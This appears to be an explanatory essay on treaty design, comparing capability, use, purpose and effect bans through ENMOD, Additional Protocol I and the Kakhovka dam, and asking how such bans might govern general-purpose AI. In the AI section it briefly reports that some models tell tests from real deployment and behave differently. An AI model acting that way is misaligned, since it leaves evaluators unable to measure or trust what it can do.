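# Treaties that prohibit harmful effects, and whether they could serve as models for governing AI

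## Four ways a treaty can prohibit something

An effect-based ban prohibits a defined harmful result, whatever technology produces it. The best-known examples concern the environment in wartime. The Environmental Modification Convention of 1976 (ENMOD) bars hostile manipulation of natural processes with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions on the conduct of war, bars methods of warfare that are meant or expected to do widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage. The International Committee of the Red Cross factsheet *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* compares the two. Most arms treaties instead prohibit a kind of weapon or a way of using it. Governments that want to limit the dangers of advanced AI could likewise prohibit certain AI systems, certain uses of them, or the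 harm they do.

### Treaties and the papers around them

A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a party as a state that has accepted a treaty's obligations and for which the treaty is in force. Signing is often not enough to become a party, because many treaties also require ratification, a state's formal confirmation of its consent. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has 189 parties and four states that have only signed, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, *Biological Weapons Convention*). A treaty's negotiating record consists of the drafts, statements and agreed interpretations that diplomats leave behind. Lawyers may use it to confirm what a treaty means, or to settle the meaning where the words are ambiguous or lead to an absurd result. For example, "Understandings" that are not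 part of ENMOD define its key adjectives. At a review conference, the parties examine how a treaty is working and can agree on a reading of its text. The Biological Weapons Convention does not expressly forbid the use of biological weapons, but its review conference declared that use would violate the convention because nobody can use a weapon without possessing it (International Institute of Humanitarian Law, 2021).

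### The four types

A capability-based ban prohibits making or having a thing because of what it can do, whether or not anyone ever uses it. For example, in the text of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their ground-launched missiles with a "range capability" of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and to possess none afterwards. The treaty defined the range of a new type of ballistic missile as the greatest range to which its owner had tested it, and the range of a new cruise missile as the distance it could fly, in its standard design, before running out of fuel. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports that the US State Department, in each of its compliance reports from 2014 to 2018, found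 Russia in violation of its obligation not to possess, produce or flight-test a cruise missile of the prohibited range. The United States withdrew in August 2019, and the treaty ended.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 is a use-based ban, which prohibits a particular use of a technology but leaves the technology otherwise lawful. It outlawed using poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war, after the gas attacks of the First World War. As *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990) points out, states remained free to develop, make, stockpile and transfer these weapons. Many states also attached reservations, formal statements that limit what a state accepts, to keep a right to retaliate in kind. According to Bernauer, even a state with no chemical weapons could acquire some after a chemical attack and use them against the attacker.

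A purpose-based ban depends on what the holder of an item intends to do with it. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, as reprinted by the National Academies Press, says that parties may never develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins if the kind or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A vaccine laboratory may therefore keep a small culture of anthrax, but a government would struggle to justify holding a tonne of it.

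The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 rests on the same idea, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion. *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, by the OPCW, which oversees the convention, explains that every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder has it for a purpose that the convention permits, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. A waterworks may therefore keep chlorine to treat water, but chlorine in a bomb is a chemical weapon. The drafters defined the permitted purposes and left "chemical weapons purposes" undefined, so the rule also covers toxic chemicals that nobody has yet developed. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* stresses this advantage.

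Bernauer discusses a harder case from the negotiations, the binary shell, which carries two chemicals that combine into a poison only on the way to the target. Future shells might use ingredients so common in commerce that no treaty could ban them outright. The general purpose criterion would still cover them, but inspectors cannot directly observe what a chemical is intended for. The negotiators therefore added lists of particular chemicals, which give inspectors something definite to check during verification (the means by which parties find out whether others are complying).

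The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is the clearest case of an effect-based clause. Its first article, in the Centre for International Law's *1963 Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests*, bans nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water. It also bans them anywhere else if the explosion "causes radioactive debris to be present outside the territorial limits" of the state responsible. In practice, this debris clause concerns underground explosions. It applies regardless of the device's size or design, and regardless of the explosion's purpose, since the article covers both weapon tests and "any other nuclear explosion". The clause sets no minimum level of damage, so on a literal reading any debris that crosses the border is a breach.

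These labels fit single clauses better than whole treaties. The same article of the test ban prohibits every nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, wherever the debris goes, which is a ban on an activity. The INF Treaty banned missiles by capability, but a ballistic missile could be exempt because of its purpose if it was developed and tested solely to intercept objects away from the earth's surface. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits possession as well as use, and Bernauer identified toxicity, purpose, quantity and effect as possible elements of its definition of a weapon. ENMOD applies only where there is both a hostile purpose and a minimum effect. *Regulating new tools of warfare*, from the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, divides the field differently, into structural limits on weapons, operational limits on their use, export controls and confidence-building measures.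 That scheme is useful for describing arms control in general, but it has no separate category for purpose or effect.

### One flood, four rules

Suppose two states share a river and want a treaty against flooding each other's land. They could ban the possession of explosives large enough to breach a dam, ban attacks on dams, ban any hostile attempt to flood the neighbour, or ban the flooding itself. The table shows which events would break each rule.

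| What a state does | No large explosives (capability) | No attacks on dams (use) | No hostile attempt to flood (purpose) | No flooding across the border (effect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stores large explosives for quarrying | Breach | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| Bombs a dam to flood the valley below, but the dam holds | Breach | Breach | Breach | No breach |
| Opens its own dam to flood an enemy army across the border | No breach | No breach | Breach | Breach |
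| Builds a power dam that backs water up over the border | No breach | No breach | No breach | Breach |
| Neglects a dam, which bursts and floods the neighbour | No breach | No breach | No breach | Breach |

The ban on explosives is probably the easiest to verify, since inspectors can count explosives. But it is poorly targeted, because it stops work at the quarry and doesn't restrict how the sluice gates are used.

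Article 56 of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations if the attack "may cause" a release of dangerous forces, such as floodwater, and severe losses among civilians. Michael Schmitt, in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Dams* (2022), identifies three limits. Damage to civilian property does not count towards the "severe losses". A dam can lose its protection if it gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations. The article covers only "attacks", a term that excludes a state's destruction of its own dam to flood an enemy's line of advance. Schmitt also notes from the negotiating record that the drafters chose "may" over "is likely", so the rule covers a release that was objectively foreseeable even if it was not probable.

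The restriction to attacks became important in June 2023, when the Kakhovka dam in Ukraine broke and flooded villages and thousands of hectares of farmland. According to ELIAMEP, a Greek research institute, the available evidence suggests that Russia, which controlled the dam, blew it up, but there is no conclusive proof of who was responsible. Mara Tignino and colleagues explain in the Lieber Institute's *International Law and Accountability for the Nova Kakhovka Dam Disaster* (2023) that if Russia did so, it could argue that demolishing a dam under its own control was not an attack. They add that the rules protecting drinking-water supplies and the natural environment could still apply, because they do not depend on an attack.

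A ban on hostile attempts removes that difficulty, because it covers any method. But it has a demanding mental element, meaning what an actor must intend, know or be able to foresee before a rule is broken. A state that floods its neighbour to generate cheap electricity, or lets a dam decay, has no hostile aim. According to an article in Lawfare on the Kakhovka dam, even an accident could make Russia responsible under the law of occupation if neglect led to it. A ban on hostile attempts would not cover such an accident.

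The International Joint Commission's *Boundary Waters Treaty*, signed in 1909, comes close to banning the flood itself. Canada and the United States each agreed not to permit dams or other obstructions in certain waters "the effect of which is to raise the natural level of waters" across the border, unless a joint commission approves them. The rule applies even to a power company that means no harm. But the clause covers only specified structures, and a burst dam is not among them. The broader rule in the table would cover every flood that a state causes. Its drafters would have to decide how much water counts, and how to establish which state is responsible (attribution) when heavy rain and an open gate have both contributed.

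### Before the harm and after it

The ban on explosives applies from the day a state acquires them. Read literally, the ban on flooding applies only once a flood occurs, so it does not cover the failed bombing in the table. Careful drafting can reduce this difference in timing.

The Boundary Waters Treaty has rules that apply before construction and after an injury. The commission must approve the work before construction, and if a project would raise the water across the border, it must require suitable protection and indemnity for the people the project may injure. After an injury, a different article gives the victims of a diversion the same legal remedies as if the injury had happened in the country where the diversion took place. Justice Canada's *International Boundary Waters Treaty Act* (2003) goes further than the treaty's wording by covering obstructions whose effect "is or is likely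 to raise" the water level, so a sound forecast can establish a breach before the water rises.

The test ban's debris clause has no such word. Parties do promise to "prevent" prohibited explosions, so a government planning an underground test has good reason to estimate where the debris will go. But a breach depends on what the explosion causes, and it can't be proved until debris has appeared abroad. By then, the law can provide only a remedy. Tignino and colleagues argue that the state responsible for the Kakhovka disaster owes full reparation, which can include compensation. But the reservoir had supplied drinking water to at least 700,000 people, and money can replace that supply only slowly. A rule that applies only after harm occurs is less useful the harder the harm is to repair.

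### Why general-purpose AI complicates the choice

An AI model is a program that has learned from large amounts of data, and an AI system is a model together with the software that lets people use it. Advanced AI deployment means putting one of the most capable general-purpose systems to real work, whether for the public, for paying customers, inside a government or within the company that built it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) uses the term "general-purpose" for the systems it covers. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* explains the term as meaning models and systems that can perform a wide range of tasks in different contexts.

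That range makes the drafting difficult. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports that general-purpose AI can find weaknesses in software and write code to exploit them, and that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use it in their operations. Defenders need to find the same weaknesses to repair them, so a ban on models with this capability would take it away from attackers and defenders alike. Capability is also harder to measure than a missile's range. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some models can distinguish a test from real deployment and behave differently, so a test result may understate what a model can do.

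A use-based ban would not restrict defenders, but someone would have to list the forbidden uses and constantly revise the list. Project Ploughshares calls emerging technologies of this sort "omni-use" because they have so many military, civilian and private applications.

The general purpose criterion looks more promising, since it was designed for materials with good and bad uses. However, applying it requires evidence of purpose, which AI models mostly do not provide. A chemical stockpile too large for any factory's needs is evidence of a hidden purpose. But the same copy of a model can write school lessons and malicious code, and nothing about the copy shows which use its owner intended. The developer and the user may also have different purposes, so a treaty would have to specify whose purpose counts.

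An effect-based ban avoids this sorting, because its drafters need to describe only the harm. They could in principle do so before anyone knows which system will cause it. That would be unusual in arms control, where most bans have come after the harm had been seen in war. Project Ploughshares names the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons as a major exception, but the protocol's negotiators already knew which weapon they wanted to stop.

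## What ENMOD prohibits and how its text was negotiated

The negotiators of ENMOD knew far less about the weapons they wanted to stop. Apart from rainmaking and some much older methods, most of the techniques they discussed in Geneva in 1975 and 1976 did not exist, and many still do not. The ban they wrote describes a harmful effect and, very broadly, a method of causing it, the "environmental modification technique". Most of the argument about ENMOD since then has been about the method.

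### Articles I and II, phrase by phrase

In Article I of the United Nations' ENMOD Convention (1976), parties promise not to engage in "military or any other hostile use" of environmental modification techniques. The ban covers only techniques that have "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" and are the means of destruction, damage or injury to another party. Parties also promise not to help or encourage anyone else to break the ban. Article II defines the techniques as those that change the earth, including its living things, crust, waters and atmosphere, or outer space "through the deliberate manipulation of natural processes".

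Because the ban covers hostile use, it also applies in peacetime. A state that dries up a rival's rivers to weaken it can break the rule even without armed conflict. *How Much is Too Much?* (Paul 1992) reports that participants in a workshop sponsored by Canada's foreign ministry agreed on this unanimously.

Peaceful uses remain lawful under Article III, but the treaty does not define "peaceful". Vöneky (2020), in *Limiting the Misuse of the Environment during Peacetime and War*, argues that a government cannot establish that a use is peaceful merely by declaring a peaceful purpose. If no peaceful explanation is plausible, the use counts as hostile unless the government proves otherwise. But one plausible peaceful purpose is enough to keep research on a technique lawful. Turkey asked for a clearer line between peaceful and hostile purposes when it signed the treaty, and it has never ratified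 it.

"Technique" is probably the least certain word in either article. It can mean any way of doing something, or a method that takes scientific skill. The text sets no minimum level of sophistication.

The term "deliberate manipulation" excludes by-products of other activities. Joseph Martin, the American representative at the talks, explained in August 1975 that the ban did not cover incidental damage such as bomb craters and vehicle exhaust. Vöneky reads the term as requiring only that the manipulation be deliberate, so that a state can break the rule without foreseeing how much damage would follow.

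ENMOD's ban covers only damage to another party to the treaty. It excludes damage to non-parties and damage within a state's own borders, so Paul worried that governments could use the same methods against unwanted minorities at home. Some delegations wanted to protect every state, but the majority thought that non-parties would then have no incentive to join. Vöneky concludes that the wording also excludes the high seas, although including them would better fit the ban's purpose.

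Lawyers disagree about whether harm must occur for a state to breach ENMOD. Rüdiger Wolfrum reads the treaty as not covering a mere attempt. Vöneky replies that the promise "not to engage" in hostile use also covers earlier steps, including developing a technique for hostile purposes. If Wolfrum is right, ENMOD applies only after the damage, like the ban on flooding in the river example.

Rainmaking is an example of how the conditions combine. Suppose an air force seeds clouds over a neighbouring country through a whole wet season, and the floods ruin the harvest. The air force has deliberately manipulated rainfall for a military purpose, the effects are serious, and they have harmed the neighbour. This breaches the treaty if both states are parties. It would not be a breach if the neighbour had never joined the treaty, if the pilots were trying to end a drought at home, or if the rain only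 made one road muddy for a week.

The Understandings add a list of phenomena that these techniques could cause, including earthquakes, tsunamis, "an upset in the ecological balance of a region", and changes in weather, climate, ocean currents, the ozone layer or the ionosphere (the electrically charged upper atmosphere). The list is explicitly incomplete, and its legal weight is uncertain. UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* describes the Understandings as an "integral part" of the convention, while Vöneky treats them only as part of its negotiating record.

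### What the United States expected to give up

The treaty has its origins in the Vietnam War. American forces sprayed millions of litres of herbicide, most notoriously Agent Orange, to destroy the jungle. From 1966 to 1972 they also seeded clouds over Southeast Asia. According to *Paper Prepared by Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*, the extra rain was meant to slow North Vietnamese infiltration by softening roads, causing landslides and washing out river crossings. A 1975 article from the Carnegie Council put the cost at $21.6 million between 1967 and 1972, and reported a Pentagon estimate that rainfall was sometimes 30 per cent above average. Guhin, however, called the results "limited and unquantifiable".

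The rainmaking alarmed the US Senate more than the herbicides did. After press reports exposed the programme in 1972, Senator Claiborne Pell sponsored a resolution calling for a treaty to ban environmental modification as a weapon of war. The Senate adopted the resolution in July 1973 by 82 votes to 10. It also called for a ban on research into such weapons, which ENMOD does not expressly prohibit.

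The administration then examined which military options such a treaty would take away. In a 1974 study the Department of Defense found no existing ability to alter the oceans, the ground or the ionosphere in a controlled, militarily useful way. Even for fog and rain, it concluded, the "state-of-the-art is minimal". Guhin's summary for the White House was similar. Rainmaking would help an army only when suitable weather coincided with a tactical opportunity. A state that altered the climate might damage its own, and nobody could control the effects of an artificial earthquake or tsunami.

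Officials disagreed about how much to prohibit. The Joint Chiefs of Staff preferred no restraints. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted to ban all clearly hostile uses, including local rainmaking. The Office of the Secretary of Defense proposed banning only techniques with long-term, widespread or especially severe effects. The Joint Chiefs found this acceptable because they did not expect it to seriously damage the country's military posture.

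In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, national security adviser Henry Kissinger told President Ford that critics would object that the United States was renouncing techniques that were only theoretically possible, and "not the things we know how to do and have done". He recommended the middle course anyway. He did not think the military case for keeping fog and rain as weapons was strong, but he doubted that anyone could detect their tactical use, whereas large-scale modification would be easier to verify. In October 1974, Kissinger informed the agencies in *National Security Decision Memorandum 277* that Ford had chosen this option, so the treaty's threshold began as Pentagon wording.

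These papers are good evidence that the US government expected to lose little of military value, because they were secret advice to the people making the decision and were written frankly, even about the embarrassing part. However, the Department of Defense thought altering the ionosphere could have significant military uses, such as disrupting radio and the detection of missile launches. Guhin's options left the ionosphere aside, but it later appeared in the Understandings. Guhin also counted "continuous and extended" rainmaking among the activities the middle option would prohibit, so repeating the whole Vietnam campaign might have been unlawful even on the Pentagon's terms.

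### From the Soviet draft to the General Assembly

In July 1974, President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev agreed in Moscow to hold bilateral talks. Before the United States had a text, the Soviet government asked the UN General Assembly in August to take up the subject and presented its own draft convention in September.

The Soviet draft was much broader than what the United States had in mind. It would have banned developing environmental weapons as well as using them, which made it partly a ban on capabilities. Its list of forbidden changes included some ancient methods of war, such as flooding land, draining rivers and burning vegetation. The Soviet delegate spoke of redirected hurricanes and melted ice caps, but also of herbicides and firestorms.

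In December 1974 the General Assembly sent the matter to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, a Geneva body in which about 30 states negotiated arms treaties. The following summer, Canada gave the committee an influential paper that listed both hypothetical and feasible techniques. The feasible ones included large-scale burning of vegetation, the diversion of rivers, and artificial avalanches and landslides. Sweden condensed the paper into a list that also mentioned the destruction of dams.

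By then American officials considered the Soviet text unacceptable and wanted to counter it with their own. After three rounds of bilateral talks, the two governments submitted identical drafts on 21 August 1975. The drafts used the American threshold and omitted the Soviet examples of rivers and burning vegetation. It is unclear why the Soviet government made these concessions. Much of the remaining structure was familiar to the delegates because, as Vöneky points out, the Biological Weapons Convention had served as a kind of model.

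The other members of the committee set up a working group in 1976 to consider amendments to the superpowers' text, and won several. The examples of earthquakes and tsunamis were moved from Article II to an Understanding because some delegations feared that a list in the treaty itself would narrow its scope. Delegates who asked what the threshold words meant got agreed definitions. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the revised draft also added periodic review conferences and a committee of experts to look into suspected violations.

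Several states wanted to remove the treaty's threshold but could not get consensus. Sweden, Argentina, West Germany and Pakistan also asked, without success, for more realistic examples in the list. The Swedish delegate complained that the existing examples made the threshold look higher than it was. Martin answered that the list was meant to contain only phenomena that would always exceed the threshold, so that nobody could dispute them.

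The General Assembly approved the convention on 10 December 1976 by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions. Vöneky names the opponents as Albania, Ecuador, Grenada, Kenya, Kuwait, Mexico, Panama and Zambia. The treaty entered into force in October 1978, and the US Senate consented to ratification the next year by 98 votes to 0.

### Nature as a weapon, or any deliberate damage to nature

The best-known commentators think that ENMOD has a narrow scope. Adam Roberts distinguishes damage to the environment from damage "by the forces of the environment", and thinks the treaty covers only the latter. Yoram Dinstein writes that a natural process must be "the instrument harnessed (as a weapon) for wreaking havoc". On this view, a state breaks the treaty by triggering a tsunami but not by burning down a forest. In 2019, Emily Crawford called ENMOD a "toothless tiger" whose aims seemed better suited to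 science fiction.

A good deal of evidence supports the narrow reading. "Manipulation" of a natural process suggests steering it, and a fire that kills trees does not obviously steer anything. The preamble refers to "new means of warfare" and to the possibilities that scientific advances may open. Most of the phenomena listed in the Understandings are spectacular. The American papers of 1974 also show that the United States, one of the two principal drafters, was thinking about the weather and future techniques, and did not want to restrict ordinary methods of war.

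Joanna Jarose, a legal scholar at the University of Adelaide, argued in 2024 that the treaty also covers burning, poisoning and other low-technology methods. The Lieber Institute's *ENMOD* (2025) gives a shorter version of the argument. Jarose first points out that the text does not require a method to be new. The spectacular examples are weak evidence that the treaty is limited to advanced methods, because Martin had explained that they were only the clearest cases. One of them, an upset in the ecological balance of a region, does not require advanced science.

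Jarose also relies on the negotiations. The Canadian and Swedish lists, presented earlier in the summer session at which the identical drafts arrived, had included diverting rivers and burning vegetation. Martin set out the American position again on 4 March 1976, at a meeting recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 1662 From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* (1976). He explained that month that the convention concerned intended environmental effects, not the incidental effects of other weapons. That distinction depends on whether a state meant to change the environment, not on how advanced its equipment was. South Korea took a similar view when it later joined the treaty, declaring that deliberately changing the natural state of rivers would count as an environmental modification technique.

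The table applies the two readings to acts between parties, on the assumption that the effects pass the threshold.

| Hostile act | Only nature used as a weapon | Any deliberate method |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering a tsunami | Covered | Covered |
| Seeding clouds to flood farmland | Covered | Covered |
| Breaching a dam to flood a valley | Doubtful | Covered |
| Burning a forest to destroy it | Not covered | Covered |
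| Shelling a base and accidentally starting a forest fire | Not covered | Not covered |

It is unclear whether the narrow reading covers destroying a dam. Flowing water does the damage, which seems to meet Roberts's criterion. But Vöneky reports that most scholars exclude burning oil wells because wells are human-made installations. Dams are too. Jarose has argued that if Russia intentionally destroyed the Kakhovka dam, it probably violated ENMOD, since it used the flow of water to cause a damaging flood. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the treaty.

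### The herbicide question

The parties had two formal opportunities to settle whether the treaty covered existing techniques as well as new ones. At the first review conference, in 1984, delegations disagreed, and the final declaration did not resolve the question. In the same declaration, vLex reports, the parties affirmed that they had "faithfully observed" the treaty.

The second conference met in September 1992, after the Gulf War had made the question urgent. In 1991 Iraqi forces had set fire to Kuwait's oil wells and released oil into the Gulf. Argentina called this a clear example of what ENMOD prohibited, or would have prohibited if Iraq had been a party (it had signed the treaty but not ratified it). According to Paul, however, experts at the Canadian workshop doubted that anyone could prove Iraq meant to damage the environment, since it might have wanted only to obstruct or impoverish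 the victors.

The conference agreed on herbicides but not on oil fires. It declared that ENMOD prohibits the hostile use of herbicides to modify the environment if this "upsets the ecological balance of a region" and thereby has effects on another party above the treaty's threshold. The General Assembly confirmed this conclusion that year. Only 32 of the 55 parties attended the conference, but Vöneky considers that the declaration can still count as a subsequent agreement on the treaty's meaning, which carries more weight than the negotiating record. The declaration does not prohibit military uses of herbicides that leave a region's ecological balance intact, such as spraying weeds around a camp.

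This conclusion counts against the narrow reading. Herbicides were in common use long before 1976, and spraying a forest doesn't turn it into a weapon. If killing plants counts as manipulating a natural process, it is hard to see why burning them should not. The delegates also believed that they were restating what the negotiators had originally agreed. They relied on an exchange from April 1976, in which the British delegate asked about herbicides and Martin confirmed that the draft would prohibit their use if the effects were large enough.

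Still, the conference did not endorse the wider principle. The United Nations' record of the closing session, *Compte rendu analytique provisoire de la 6ème séance* (1992), reports that Peggy Mason of Canada spoke of a fundamental disagreement. Mason complained that some states called ENMOD a futuristic document about exotic technologies while also maintaining that it covered herbicides, which are plainly low technology. Canada and Finland thought that it covered every level of technology, and the Dutch delegate believed that the conference had recognised this. The American delegate described its subject as the narrower matter of the environment as an instrument of war.

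Jarose thinks it absurd to treat herbicides as the only old technique that ENMOD covers. The argument is logically persuasive, but statements at the closing session suggest that the parties had a diplomatic reason to settle only the herbicide question. The chairman said that the question was of primary importance to some countries because of its connection with the draft Chemical Weapons Convention, and that failure to resolve it would have caused serious problems elsewhere. Sweden also welcomed the declaration as a complement to that convention.

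The text and Martin's answer seem to be strong evidence that ENMOD's prohibition isn't limited to new technology. There is weaker evidence that every deliberate and serious injury to nature counts as a "manipulation of natural processes". Jarose suggests, for example, that China's construction of military bases on reefs in the South China Sea could breach ENMOD if it seriously harmed Vietnam's natural resources. But Article I requires the modification to be "the means" of damage to another party, and lost fish stocks look more like a side effect of building the bases.

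### An effect joined to a vague technique

ENMOD's ban depends on the method used, although a ban based on effects should make the method irrelevant. On the narrow reading, a state that triggers a volcanic eruption has used a prohibited technique, while a state that burns an equal area of forest has not, even if the victim loses the same number of homes and fields. The agreed definitions of the threshold cannot help, because this reading excludes the fire however much damage it does.

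No major military power was likely to accept a treaty under which any large crater field might be a violation, and the technique clause allowed Martin to assure delegates that ENMOD did not cover ordinary weapons. But the words "deliberate" and "hostile" could have excluded much of the ordinary use of weapons without a separate category of techniques. Jarose's reading comes close to relying on those words alone. It treats ENMOD as a ban on intentionally changing the environment in order to harm another party, whatever the tool. The category of techniques then does little to narrow the treaty, and whether an act is a violation depends mostly on the state's purpose.

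Vague wording probably also made the treaty easier to conclude. The United States and the Netherlands both supported the text, though they seem to have interpreted it differently. American officials had chosen a threshold that would still allow local rainmaking. In the General Assembly's debate, a Dutch delegate said it was hard to find any hostile activity the draft would still permit, and could offer only minor examples such as clearing fog or diverting a creek near a border.

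The disagreement returned in 1992 and was harder to resolve. Mason argued that nobody could call the treaty effective until the parties clarified what it covered. Canada and several other states therefore considered asking for the committee of experts to meet before the end of 1994. In 2020, Vöneky found that no party had ever activated the committee.

A closed list of techniques would have made the prohibition clearer to states, but a list written in 1976 would have omitted techniques developed later. Vöneky thinks ENMOD's open definition already covers gene drives, which spread a chosen genetic change through a wild population, and methods of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. Neither is on the list in the Understandings. The hostile-use condition still applies to both, so a government that cooled its own climate in good faith and disrupted its neighbour's rains would not breach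 the treaty.

### ENMOD in 2026

These newer technologies are part of the case for reviving the treaty. In March 2026 Murphy and Obregón Gieseken, two legal advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross, argued in *ENMOD* that science has now made possible what the drafters imagined. They add that climate change may make armies more inclined to alter the environment, that damaged ecosystems recover more slowly, and that investigators can now document harm much better. Their first point is more convincing for biotechnology and climate engineering than for earthquakes, which nobody knows how to direct at a target. They also accept Jarose's view that low-technology methods count, and if that is right, the treaty's relevance never depended on scientific advances.

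At last count, ENMOD had 78 parties, far fewer than the Biological Weapons Convention, and only nine of them had joined in the previous 20 years. China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are parties, but France is not. In October 2024, Nigeria and the member states of the European Union pledged to consider acceding, though all but a few EU members already belonged.

No third review conference has taken place. The UN Secretary-General asked the parties in 2013 whether they wanted one, and fewer than the required ten replied in favour. A majority of the parties can still request a conference, and any party can ask the Secretary-General to convene the committee of experts.

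## How much damage is too much under ENMOD and Additional Protocol I

ENMOD applies to effects that are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". It has had no review conference since 1992, and its harm threshold still rests on definitions from 1976. Articles 35(3) and 55 of Additional Protocol I, which governments concluded a year after those definitions, apply to damage that is "widespread, long-term and severe", but the Protocol defines none of these terms. Damage that meets the Protocol's threshold is far rarer, partly because it must meet all three conditions rather than any one of them, and partly because several of the Protocol's negotiators took "long-term" to mean decades, while ENMOD's took "long-lasting" to mean months.

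### What the adjectives mean

The Understandings, printed in the United Nations' *Report of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament* (1976), define ENMOD's three criteria for harmful effects, only one of which has to be met. An effect is widespread if it covers an area of several hundred square kilometres. It is long-lasting if it continues for months, or about a season. It is severe if it seriously or significantly disrupts or harms people's lives, natural or economic resources, or other assets.

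The United States no longer assumes, as its negotiator Martin did, that every phenomenon listed in the Understandings would exceed the threshold. Biggerstaff and Schmitt (2023), in *Protecting the environment in armed conflict*, note that the current US military manual says only that such effects are "likely". Under the US reading, an army that set off a minor earthquake in a remote area would probably not break the treaty.

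The Protocol's negotiators left no comparable definitions. *Guidelines on the Protection of the Natural Environment in Armed Conflict* (2020), a restatement of the law by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reports that delegates explained "widespread" only as the "scope or area affected", and "severe" only as the damage's prejudicial effect on the civilian population. They discussed "long-term" more fully, and some measured it in decades, with 20 or 30 years as a minimum. Biotope, a working group on the environmental provisions, had in mind a period of perhaps ten years or more, but it didn't specify one because nobody could say with certainty how long the damage might last.

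Delegates were clearer about what they wanted to exclude, and assumed that the ordinary damage of conventional battles, such as craters and shattered trees, would normally fall below the threshold. They also excluded the battlefield destruction in France in the First World War. That example fits badly with a requirement that damage last for decades. Bouvier (1991), in *Protection of the natural environment in time of armed conflict*, observes that some battlefields of both world wars were still dangerous or unfit for farming because of mines and shells in the soil. The delegates seem to have excluded the Western Front because it was ordinary warfare, however long the damage lasted.

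The best evidence of how large an area "widespread" means in Additional Protocol I comes from the Vietnam War, which prompted the rule. At the conference, one delegation cited the use of 90,000 tons of defoliants and herbicides on about 25,000 square kilometres of South Vietnam. But the rule could also cover damage to smaller areas. The ICRC reads "widespread" as several hundred square kilometres, as in ENMOD, and a US Army legal handbook says this is probably right.

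Duration is harder to settle. In 2009 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) recommended ENMOD's definitions as the starting point for all three of the Protocol's terms, which could shorten "long-term" towards a single season and make the Protocol much easier to apply. But in 1977, states including Argentina, Egypt, Italy and Mexico said the two treaties' terms had different meanings. The ICRC also thinks a season is too short for the ecosystem damage the Protocol's drafters had in mind, and suggests a period of years, possibly around 10 to 30.

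The ICRC wants armies to judge all three conditions by current scientific knowledge. This is persuasive for duration, since scientists now know that some contaminants last a long time and build up in living things. It is less persuasive for area, where the guidelines suggest that wiping out a species in a small habitat could count as widespread damage because extinction has global effects. The negotiators did write "scope or area", but on this reading "widespread" hardly limits anything.

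### What changes when "or" becomes "and"

ENMOD joins its criteria with "or", while the Protocol uses "and", and the two treaties require damage to last for different lengths of time. To show the effect of each difference separately, the table adds a hypothetical middle version that keeps ENMOD's definitions but joins them with "and". For the Protocol, the table assumes that damage must cover several hundred square kilometres and last at least ten years. The cases are invented and assumed to meet the treaties' other conditions.

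| Invented case | ENMOD ("or") | ENMOD's definitions joined by "and" | Additional Protocol I ("and", ten years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floods ruin the crops on 500 square kilometres for four months | Above | Above | Below |
| Ash covers 500 square kilometres of pasture for two weeks, and a few sheep die | Above | Below | Below |
| Poison makes a valley of 5 square kilometres, home to 2,000 people, uninhabitable for 40 years | Above | Below | Below |
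| A landslide buries 3 square kilometres of a town and kills 10,000 people | Above | Below | Below |
| Herbicide kills 2,000 square kilometres of forest for 30 years and poisons a region's drinking water | Above | Above | Above |
| Rain floods 40 square kilometres of empty scrub for a week | Below | Below | Below |

Five of the six cases meet ENMOD's threshold, which requires damage to be widespread, long-lasting or severe. Only two would meet it if the damage had to be all three. If the damage also had to last ten years, only the herbicide would. The landslide kills 10,000 people but does not meet the Protocol's threshold because it affects too small an area, though the Protocol's rules protecting civilians would still apply. ENMOD has the opposite weakness, because the ash meets its threshold on area alone, although it does little harm.

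The Protocol has a higher damage threshold than ENMOD because its negotiators wanted such a broad and strict ban to apply rarely. ENMOD covers only the deliberate manipulation of natural processes, which excludes most of what armies do, however much damage it causes. The Protocol covers damage from any method of warfare, even when the damage is only a side effect. Its ban is also absolute. The ICRC explains that an army cannot justify damage above the threshold by military necessity, or by arguing that the damage was proportionate to the advantage gained.

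The treaties were also meant for different kinds of harm. Bouvier distinguishes ENMOD's "geophysical" warfare, which might trigger a hurricane or an earthquake, from the Protocol's "environmental" warfare, which upsets vital balances in nature. The consequences of a storm may last a season, whereas a ruined ecosystem can take decades to recover. Even so, Bouvier worried that giving different meanings to nearly identical words would hamper both treaties, and hoped that governments would harmonise them, which they have not done.

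### Two articles for one kind of damage

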